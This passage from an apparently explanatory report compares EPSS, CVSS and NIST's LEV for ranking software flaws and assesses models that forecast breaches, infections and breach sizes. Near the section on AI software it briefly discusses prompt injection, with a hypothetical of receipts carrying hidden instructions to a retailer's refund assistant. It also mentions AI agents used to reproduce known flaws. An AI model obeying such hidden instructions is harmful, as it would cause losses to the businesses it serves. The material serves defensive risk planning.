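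Version 3 scored 0.779 in 2022, but the lower scores of later versions don't mean that the model has become worse. About 4% of CVEs had exploitation activity in the 2022 test, and a high score is harder to reach when exploited CVEs are rarer. Only versions 4 and 5 can be compared fairly, because the company tested them on the same data.

### An independent test with a fixed budget

Martinuz and Ceravolo, at the University of Milan, compared CVSS with version 4 of EPSS in November 2026. They reconstructed each CVE's scores as of 30 days after publication, then selected the top 5% by each system. A CVE counted as positive if CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue within the next 180 days. They excluded CVEs already in the catalogue.

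| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible CVEs | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Positives | 40 | 11 |
| Positives on the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| Positives on the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on ties | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Positives on neither list | 21 | 6 |

The range for CVSS is wide because so many flaws score exactly 9.8. In 2025, 3,743 CVEs had that score but only 1,678 of them could be selected, so the researchers took the earliest published. A team that broke ties differently could have caught from three to nine positives, still far fewer than 16.

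EPSS's lead in 2025 is probably not luck. Fourteen positives were only on the EPSS list, and three were only on the CVSS list. If the two systems were equally good and the CVEs were independent, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Martinuz and Ceravolo did not run this test because they hadn't modelled how the CVEs might depend on one another. The 2026 group is too small to show which system is better, and Martinuz and Ceravolo say that neither group supports a general conclusion.

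They also warn that the date of a KEV listing isn't the date when exploitation began, and that a CVE missing from the catalogue may still have been exploited. CVSS's results depended heavily on who assigned the scores. When the researchers used only scores from the US National Vulnerability Database, CVSS caught only one positive in 2025 and none in 2026.

Waiting 30 days also misses most of the urgent cases. By then, 92 CVEs in the 2025 group were already in the KEV catalogue, more than twice as many as CISA added in the following 180 days. When the researchers moved the decision to day 7, EPSS identified 23 of 60 positives and CVSS identified 14. A company should therefore check the catalogue for new entries daily, regardless of its monthly ranking.

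### Why the two kinds of test look so different

Empirical Security counts about 12,000 CVEs with exploitation activity every month. This measures something different from the 40 positives that Martinuz and Ceravolo had in the whole 2025 group.

| Ground truth | What counts as exploited | Number of CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| EPSS's sensor data | Any recorded attempt against a CVE of any age | About 12,000 a month |
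| VulnCheck's list | Evidence of active exploitation from many sources, including CISA | 4,599 in total |
| CISA's KEV catalogue | Known exploitation of a flaw that has a fix and matters to the US government or critical infrastructure | 1,228 in total (December 2024) |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group | A KEV listing 31 to 210 days after publication | 40 |

The figure for VulnCheck's list comes from *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

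The version 4 strategy had an efficiency of 47% on the developer's ground truth but only 0.83% in the Milan test. Most of the gap comes from the base rate, because even a list of 1,919 CVEs that contained all 40 positives would have had an efficiency of only 2.1%. The Milan test also covered only new CVEs, whereas the developer's test included old flaws that attackers have been trying to exploit for years.

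Neither ground truth is ideal for the retailer. The sensor data include harmless probes by researchers. Jacobs and colleagues can't distinguish these probes from attacks, but they believe the probes are a small share of the data. The KEV catalogue may never list an obscure shop plugin that the US government doesn't use. In December 2022, a company that fixed everything in the catalogue would have covered only 5.9% of the CVEs with sensor activity.

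### Low scores before exploitation

Critics object that EPSS scores are often low when exploitation begins and rise only afterwards. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, looked up past scores for all 1,226 CVEs then in the KEV catalogue. Only 19.9% had reached a score of 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score.

These figures somewhat understate EPSS's performance. The researchers used one score a month, so they could miss a rise in the last weeks before a listing, and their data ended before version 4. If attackers exploit a flaw before anyone publishes it, no CVE exists for EPSS to score. A cut-off of 0.5 is also much stricter than a team needs. In the December 2022 test, fixing everything scored above 0.088 would have covered 82% of exploited CVEs.

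A model with accurate probabilities will also give low scores to some flaws that are later exploited. If 100,000 CVEs each have a 0.5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 500 of them. A company that ignored one of those 500 because of its low score could still be attacked through it.

The developers reply that EPSS is "pre-threat intelligence", for use when nobody has evidence of exploitation. If such evidence exists, they say, it should override the score. They deliberately don't give the model the sensor records of past exploitation as an input, because it then relied too much on past attacks and became worse at predicting new ones. (Version 3 did use a CVE's presence in the KEV catalogue as an input, so it had some information about the past.)

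Empirical Security accepts that predicting exploitation is pointless when a company can already observe it. Its commercial model uses past exploitation activity. Empirical Security's *Performance* claims that nine out of ten CVEs in the model's top 2% showed exploitation activity after the model scored them. The claim is believable, but predicting that attacks will continue is much easier than predicting new ones. In the version 3 data, exploited CVEs had recorded activity on an average of more than 500 separate days.

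### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

In May 2025, NIST proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which estimates whether somebody has already observed exploitation of a CVE. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, calculate it by combining the CVE's past EPSS scores, one from the start of each 30-day period:

LEV = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × … × (1 − latest score)

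If the latest period is incomplete, they reduce its score in proportion. Ten periods with a score of 0.05 each give an LEV of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40. In one of their examples, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 0.16, but its scores over 20 periods combined to an LEV of 0.70.

Mell and Spring suggest using LEV to estimate how many exploited flaws are missing from a KEV list. They also suggest ranking CVEs by a score that is 1 for those on a KEV list and the higher of EPSS and LEV for the rest. They don't want LEV to replace KEV lists, since even a list of all CVEs with an LEV above 0.1 would include less than 60% of CISA's catalogue.

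LEV's margin of error is unknown because no suitable exploitation data was available to test it. The LEV paper describes the result as a lower limit, on the grounds that past exploitation makes future exploitation more likely. But LEV could also be much too high. Suppose 100 CVEs have similar characteristics in EPSS, and attackers exploit the same five every month and never the others. EPSS would correctly give each a score of about 0.05. After 20 months, LEV would give each a 64% probability of having been exploited, although attackers have exploited only 5% of them. The sensor data suggest that repeated exploitation of the same flaws is common, so the retailer should treat a high LEV as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of an attack.

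### What the scores miss in AI software

EPSS covers AI software in the same way as any other software, provided the flaw has a CVE. One example is CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in n8n, a workflow tool that companies use to build AI agents. Martinuz and Ceravolo, who don't name the product, give its history:

| Days after publication | EPSS score | CVSS score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.035 | 9.9 | In the top 5% by both scores |
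| 30 | 0.638 | 8.8 | In the top 5% by EPSS only |
| 82 | – | – | CISA listed it as exploited |

Its early EPSS score was only 3.5%, but that was already among the highest for new CVEs. A team that ranked CVEs by score would have noticed it in the first week, while a team waiting for a score of 50% would not have. It dropped out of the top 5% by CVSS score because the National Vulnerability Database had published a lower rating than the original provider's. EPSS worked well in this case, but one case can't show how accurate its scores are for AI software in general.

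EPSS scores may be less accurate for AI software than for other software. EPSS's sensors mostly recognise known attack patterns at the edge of a company's network. They will miss the exploitation of a flaw in a model server if nobody has written a pattern for it, or if the server is deep inside the network. Version 3 also had separate variables only for vendors with at least ten CVEs, so it could learn little about the maker of a new agent framework.

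A low score also doesn't mean a flaw is hard to exploit. The AI agents that Shaikh used to reproduce known flaws succeeded about equally often regardless of the flaws' EPSS or CVSS scores. If attackers start using such agents widely, they may exploit flaws they used to ignore, and a model trained on their past behavior would underestimate the risk until its developers retrained it.

The biggest gap in EPSS is that it scores only weaknesses that have a CVE. A CVE normally identifies a flaw in a particular product, often one that a new version can fix. A prompt injection that exploits a specific fault in a product sometimes gets a CVE, but many have none because they exploit a language model's general tendency to follow instructions in its input. EPSS also gives no score to a mistake in the refund tool that the retailer wrote itself, or to flaws that researchers have found but not yet published.

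The retailer therefore has to rank such weaknesses using its own evidence. If it logs 100 receipts a day with hidden instructions, finds in tests that 2% of them work, and loses $200 each time one succeeds, its expected loss is $400 a day. That is probably a better reason to act than the EPSS score of most CVEs on the programmers' list.

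## Forecasting breaches

EPSS ranks flaws, but an insurer that covers 10,000 companies needs to predict which of those companies will suffer a breach. It usually has to do this from outside, without seeing their logs. The retailer is in the same position when it chooses a supplier for its assistant.

### Signs of a badly run network

Liu and colleagues showed in 2015 that outsiders can make such forecasts. Their 258 features describe an organisation's network as anyone on the internet can measure it:

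- Five are signs of mismanagement, such as the share of security certificates that browsers don't trust.
- 180 are daily counts of the organisation's addresses on public blacklists, with 60 days each for spam, phishing and scanning.
- 72 are statistics calculated from such counts, such as how long a bad spell lasts.
- One is the size of the network.

The study used more than 1,000 incidents between August 2013 and December 2014 from three public collections, and a comparison group of organisations drawn at random from 2.9 million registered blocks of internet addresses. It trained a random forest to tell the two groups apart. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. The trees' combined output is a risk score between 0 and 1.

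The researchers trained the forest on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half. At one threshold, it caught 90% of the victims and wrongly flagged 10% of the other organisations. At a stricter threshold, it caught 88% and wrongly flagged 4%. With a threshold of 0.85, it would have flagged four of the five biggest breaches of 2014 and missed the one at the retailer Target, which scored 0.84.

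The random forest's predictions depended more on how quickly an organisation cleaned up its blacklisted addresses, and how often they were blacklisted again, than on how many it had. Certificate problems and other signs of mismanagement predicted breaches poorly by themselves but improved the predictions a lot when combined with the other features. Forecasts a year ahead worked about as well as forecasts a month ahead. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and procedures change more slowly than the threats it faces, which would explain this result.

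One weakness of the test is that the one-month forecasts used blacklist data from different periods for the two groups. The data for victims came from the two months before each incident, while the data for all other organisations came from before the first incident in the test. If blacklists grew during 2014, the random forest could have rated victims as riskier because their data was newer. But the results held in the year-ahead test, which used the same months for both groups, so the difference in dates probably explains little of the forecasts' success.

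The choice of comparison group worries me more than the dates would suggest, and later work gives a reason to take it seriously.

The researchers usually identified a victim's network from its website, but a random block of addresses may have no website. The forest may therefore have learned, in part, to recognise organisations with a public presence.

### The same method on ten times as many incidents

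Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, rebuilt the 2015 method on a University of Maryland database of more than 15,700 incidents. They also tried using news as a new source of information. Network faults may show that an attack is feasible, but they give little evidence of whether anybody wants to carry it out.

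For each organisation, software used six questions, such as whether the organisation had been involved in any controversies, to search English-language news articles and podcast transcripts from the previous nine months. It kept up to five passages per question. The language model Llama 2 turned the passages into a list of 4,096 numbers, which a small neural network used to estimate the risk of an incident in the next 30 days.

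| Information used | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| News and podcasts only | 71.4% |
| Network features, random forest as in 2015 | 74.4% |
| Network features, neural network | 77.5% |
| Both, plus counts of political events in each country | 81.3% |

News helped most in predicting attacks by states and political activists and least in predicting those by criminals, the retailer's main concern. It also added less to forecasts a year ahead, where the combined model scored 78.6% and the model using only network features scored 77.3%.

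The sample contained 7,120 records of organisations about to suffer an incident and 9,834 of organisations that were not. In an early version, a classifier that used only the words in organisations' names reached 81.5%, slightly more than the final model achieved with all its data. Words such as "hospital" and "university" were associated with victims, and "beijing" and "cable" with non-victims. Fesenko and colleagues attribute this largely to which incidents get reported and recorded.

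To remove the shortcut, they favoured non-victims whose names the classifier had mistaken for those of victims. They also added organisations that had suffered an incident at least a year before or after the date in question. These changes make the test harder and less misleading, but the sample no longer resembles the general population of organisations. A score for names alone on the final sample would show how well the correction worked, but the paper does not report one.

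Some records also gave the date of a news article instead of the date of the attack. If a recorded date is too late, the news used for the forecast may already report the attack, so the model would not be predicting it. Corrections from a second database moved the dates of 4,700 records, typically by 25 days, which is almost the whole forecast window. In a manual check of 48 records, the corrections raised the share with correct dates from 77.1% to 91.7%. Four were still wrong, so the error rate in the full database could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

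The network features also have a timing problem. Fesenko and colleagues measured the signs of mismanagement in December 2024 but tested the models on incidents from 2024 and 2025, so for most of 2024 the measurements came after the incidents. By then, a victim might have repaired its certificates, which would make the features look less useful than they are, or the attack itself might have changed the network. The researchers stress that a forecast must use only earlier data but don't discuss this exception. The problem doesn't affect the blacklist data, which were daily, or the 71.4% result for news alone. Separate results for 2025 would show how much the timing matters.

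Matching organisations to networks also caused errors. About 10% of the matches in a checked sample were wrong, and in one case the software had assigned the Bangladeshi police's network to the Belarusian police.

### What the test sample hides

About 42% of the records in the 2026 sample are victims. A model that caught 90% of victims and wrongly flagged 10% of other organisations would have a precision of about 87% in such a sample. Among an insurer's customers, breaches are much rarer. Suppose 0.2% of them suffer one in a given month, which is an assumption and not a measured rate. Of 10,000 customers:

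- 20 suffer a breach, and the model flags 18 of them.
- 9,980 don't, and the model flags 998 of them.
- Precision is 18 / 1,016, or 1.8%.

With the stricter threshold from 2015, which gave a true positive rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 4%, precision would be 4.2%. A longer forecast window helps more. If the risk is 2.4% over a year and the true and false positive rates stay at 90% and 10%, precision rises to 18%.

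The newer models would do worse than this. Their ROC AUC doesn't determine how many victims they catch at a particular threshold, but assuming that the scores of victims and non-victims follow two bell curves of equal width gives a rough estimate. The table applies this estimate to the same 10,000 customers, with the threshold set to flag 10% of non-victims.

| Model | Victims flagged, of 20 | Precision |
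|---|---|---|
| News only | 6 | 0.6% |
| Network features, random forest | 7 | 0.7% |
| Network features, neural network | 8 | 0.8% |
| Combined | 10 | 1.0% |

The newer test deliberately uses non-victims that resemble victims, while the 2015 test used random ones, so the difference between these figures and the 90% reported in 2015 doesn't mean that forecasting has become worse. An insurer's customers probably fall somewhere between the two groups of non-victims, since they are all real companies but weren't chosen to look alike.

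### Predicting infections and the next alert

Forecasts about single machines can use much more detailed data. Bilge and colleagues' RiskTeller system uses 89 features from records of the files that appear on each computer. *Tiresias* (Shen, Mariconti and colleagues, 2018) reports that RiskTeller identified 95% of the machines that would become infected, with a 5% false positive rate. For whole enterprises, it identified 61% at the same false positive rate.

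Infections are also more common than breaches. If 5% of machines became infected in the forecast period, RiskTeller's precision for machines would be 50%. But insurers and customers usually can't get the file records RiskTeller needs, and an infected laptop is a much smaller event than a breach of the company.

Shen and colleagues built Tiresias, a system that predicts which security alert a machine will produce next. Their dataset contained 3.4 billion alerts of 4,495 types, collected over 27 days by a Symantec product that runs on about 740,000 machines a day. Tiresias uses a recurrent neural network, which processes the alerts in order and retains information about earlier ones. The researchers trained it on alerts from some machines and tested it on predicting the last alert from others.

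It was right 81% to 83% of the time. A model that used only the previous alert, like the transition probabilities for the coding agent, was right 52% to 62% of the time, and one that used the previous two was right 54% to 67% of the time. Using a longer history of alerts therefore seems to help, probably because many attacks are scripts that try a long list of exploits in a similar order.

Tiresias's accuracy later rose to as much as 93% without retraining. The rise began in December 2017, when one of the three most common alerts became about a tenth as common, so it probably reflects an easier mix of alerts. Shen and colleagues also warn that the system may fail on rare events and can't predict a type of alert it hasn't been trained on. Because it needs a machine that is already producing alerts, it might help a security team guess an intruder's next step, but an insurer can't use it to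 predict which company an intruder will choose.

### Forecasting the size of breaches

An insurer may care more about the total cost of breaches than about who suffers them. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) modelled 2,253 US breaches made public between 2005 and September 2015. It found no upward trend in their number or size.

Breach sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, but the fitted distribution has a mean of nearly 700,000 because a few huge breaches raise the average. Yearly totals therefore vary widely even when the underlying risk stays the same. In simulations with constant risk, the total number of exposed records rose by at least 282% in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. A security company had reported a rise of that size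 as evidence that the problem was getting worse.

Edwards and colleagues also published forecasts with dates, so they can be checked. The table gives the probability of at least one US breach of each size.

| Records exposed | By September 2016 | By September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 99.3% | 100% |
| 10 million or more | 53.6% | 88.9% |
| 80 million or more | 9.8% | 25.7% |
| 130 million or more | 5.8% | 16.2% |

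(For 10 million records over three years, the text of the paper gives 86.2% instead.)

The first breach of more than 10 million records came within weeks. On 1 October 2015, the credit bureau Experian announced that intruders had taken data on about 15 million people who had applied to T-Mobile. The forecasts for the largest breaches were less accurate. Yahoo announced in September 2016 that intruders had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts, and in September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax announced a breach affecting more than 140 million Americans. If such breaches are independent, a 16.2% chance of at least one implies only a 1.4% chance of two or more.

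This is evidence, but not proof, that the model underestimated the largest breaches. Yahoo's accounts belonged to people all over the world, and picking out the most surprising row of a table afterwards exaggerates the surprise. The researchers had themselves noticed that their curve fitted poorly above a million records, where errors would cost an insurer the most.

Costs add more uncertainty. One estimate the researchers used is a flat $201 per record, which would put the cost of a breach of 80 million records at $16 billion. The other grows more slowly with size:

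ln(cost in dollars) = 7.68 + 0.7584 × ln(number of records)

It gives about $2.1 billion for the same breach. The two estimates led to three-year forecasts of $8.9 billion to $179 billion and $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion, respectively, for all US breaches.

### Incidents that nobody reports

All the forecasts of breaches are based on incidents that became public. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys in which 60% to 89% of security incidents went unreported, but nobody can confirm these results.

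Unreported breaches can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 10,000 customers suffer a breach and only 20 of those breaches become public. If the model flags 90% of both the public and the unreported cases, it flags 45 victims, along with 995 customers who had no breach. The insurer would count only 18 of the 1,040 warnings as correct, or 1.7%, although the true share is 4.3%.

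A model trained to forecast breaches may instead learn which organisations report them. US hospitals must report breaches that expose the medical data of more than 500 people, which may be one reason "hospital" was such a strong sign of a victim. A model trained on such data would rate a well-run hospital as a higher risk than a careless company that keeps its breaches secret.

Missing reports may make the comparison between methods unfair, although Fesenko and colleagues argue that the gaps affect all their methods equally. Their incident database and news model both rely on press reports. Press coverage of a famous company provides more text for the model and also makes a breach more likely to be recorded, which could favour news over network features. Including past victims in the comparison group should reduce this advantage, but may not remove it.

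Defences create a similar gap, because a filter removes most attacks before they become incidents. In *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data*, Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) studied this using malicious emails sent to a research institute and a technology company. As they removed more emails from the data, daily numbers became harder to predict with both a standard statistical method and a neural network.

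Their model of random filtering explains why. Autocorrelation measures how closely a day's number follows those of earlier days. If each attack gets through with probability p, the autocorrelation shrinks by this factor:

p × variance / (p × variance + (1 − p) × mean)

The technology company received an average of 184 malicious emails a day, with a standard deviation of 163. If one email in 100 gets through, 59% of the original autocorrelation remains. If one in 1,000 does, only 13% remains, and the rest is lost in chance variation. The retailer should therefore forecast all attempted attacks, including those its filters blocked.

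### Attacks on AI systems

There appears to be no validated model that forecasts which organisations' AI systems attackers will hit. The studies above predict breaches, infections or alerts of every kind, and none reports separate results for AI systems.

The first obstacle is a lack of good data on past attacks. Only five of the 139 practitioners surveyed in 2022 described an attack on machine learning itself. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor contain many more cases, but most are not attacks on AI systems. They also include accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars, and misuse, such as fraud with faked voices. The two collections define and count incidents differently, so combining them would produce duplicates and inconsistent labels. Both depend heavily on news coverage, which favours famous companies and striking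 stories, so a less newsworthy attack, such as a theft through a refund tool, may never appear in either.

Suppose a dataset contained 60 well-dated attacks on the AI systems of identifiable companies, and the later 30 were kept for testing. If a model predicted 24 of those 30, its measured true positive rate would be 80%, but the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. The false positive rate would be easier to measure, provided the companies counted as unharmed really had not been attacked.

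AI systems also change faster than the networks in the 2015 study. The retailer might replace its model, add a tool and raise the refund limit within three months, and its earlier record would then describe a different system. Outsiders can't measure the refund limit. If the assistant runs on a supplier's machines, scans of the retailer's own addresses will miss it. Liu's team had the same difficulty with an Ohio city whose website ran on a hosting company's network, and had to use data for the hosting company's entire network instead.

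Incidents at companies that share suppliers aren't independent. One flaw in a popular agent framework could expose thousands of companies in the same week, including careful ones. Political news wouldn't have helped predict the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because it came from another company's test agents.

Some of the older evidence may still apply to AI systems. In IBM's 2026 figures, the most common causes of AI incidents were ordinary management failures, such as misconfigured cloud services. So a company that neglects its certificates may well neglect its AI systems too, though nobody has tested this.

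### Using a ranking without trusting each warning

A forecast with a precision of 1% can help someone who has to divide money or time among many organisations, even though it doesn't justify accusing any one of them.

If the combined model performs as estimated, it flags about 1,008 of the insurer's 10,000 customers, and ten of those suffer a breach within the month. The other ten breaches occur among the remaining 8,992 customers. The flagged customers' risk is about nine times as high, which could justify a higher premium even though 99 in 100 of them will not have a breach that month. The insurer would first have to check the difference against its own claims, which are a better record of breaches than press reports. It would still need to limit each payout, because one enormous breach could cost more than all the premiums it collected.

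The insurer can also use the ranking to decide whom to audit. If it inspects 100 customers a month, choosing them at random from all its customers would include an average of 0.2 that are about to suffer a breach, while choosing at random from the flagged group would include an average of one. Inspectors should look for problems that the score doesn't measure. Once companies know that untrusted certificates raise their premium, they will replace the certificates, and the score will improve even if nothing else does. Liu and colleagues treat such faults as symptoms of poor management, so fixing only the faults may leave most of the risk in place.

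These scores are too coarse to guide repairs inside one company. A group with thirty subsidiaries might use them to choose which one to inspect first, but EPSS and the company's own tests are more useful for choosing which flaw to fix there. The retailer could also rank its suppliers by score, then start with the five worst and ask each for its access rules, its logs and the date of its last security test.
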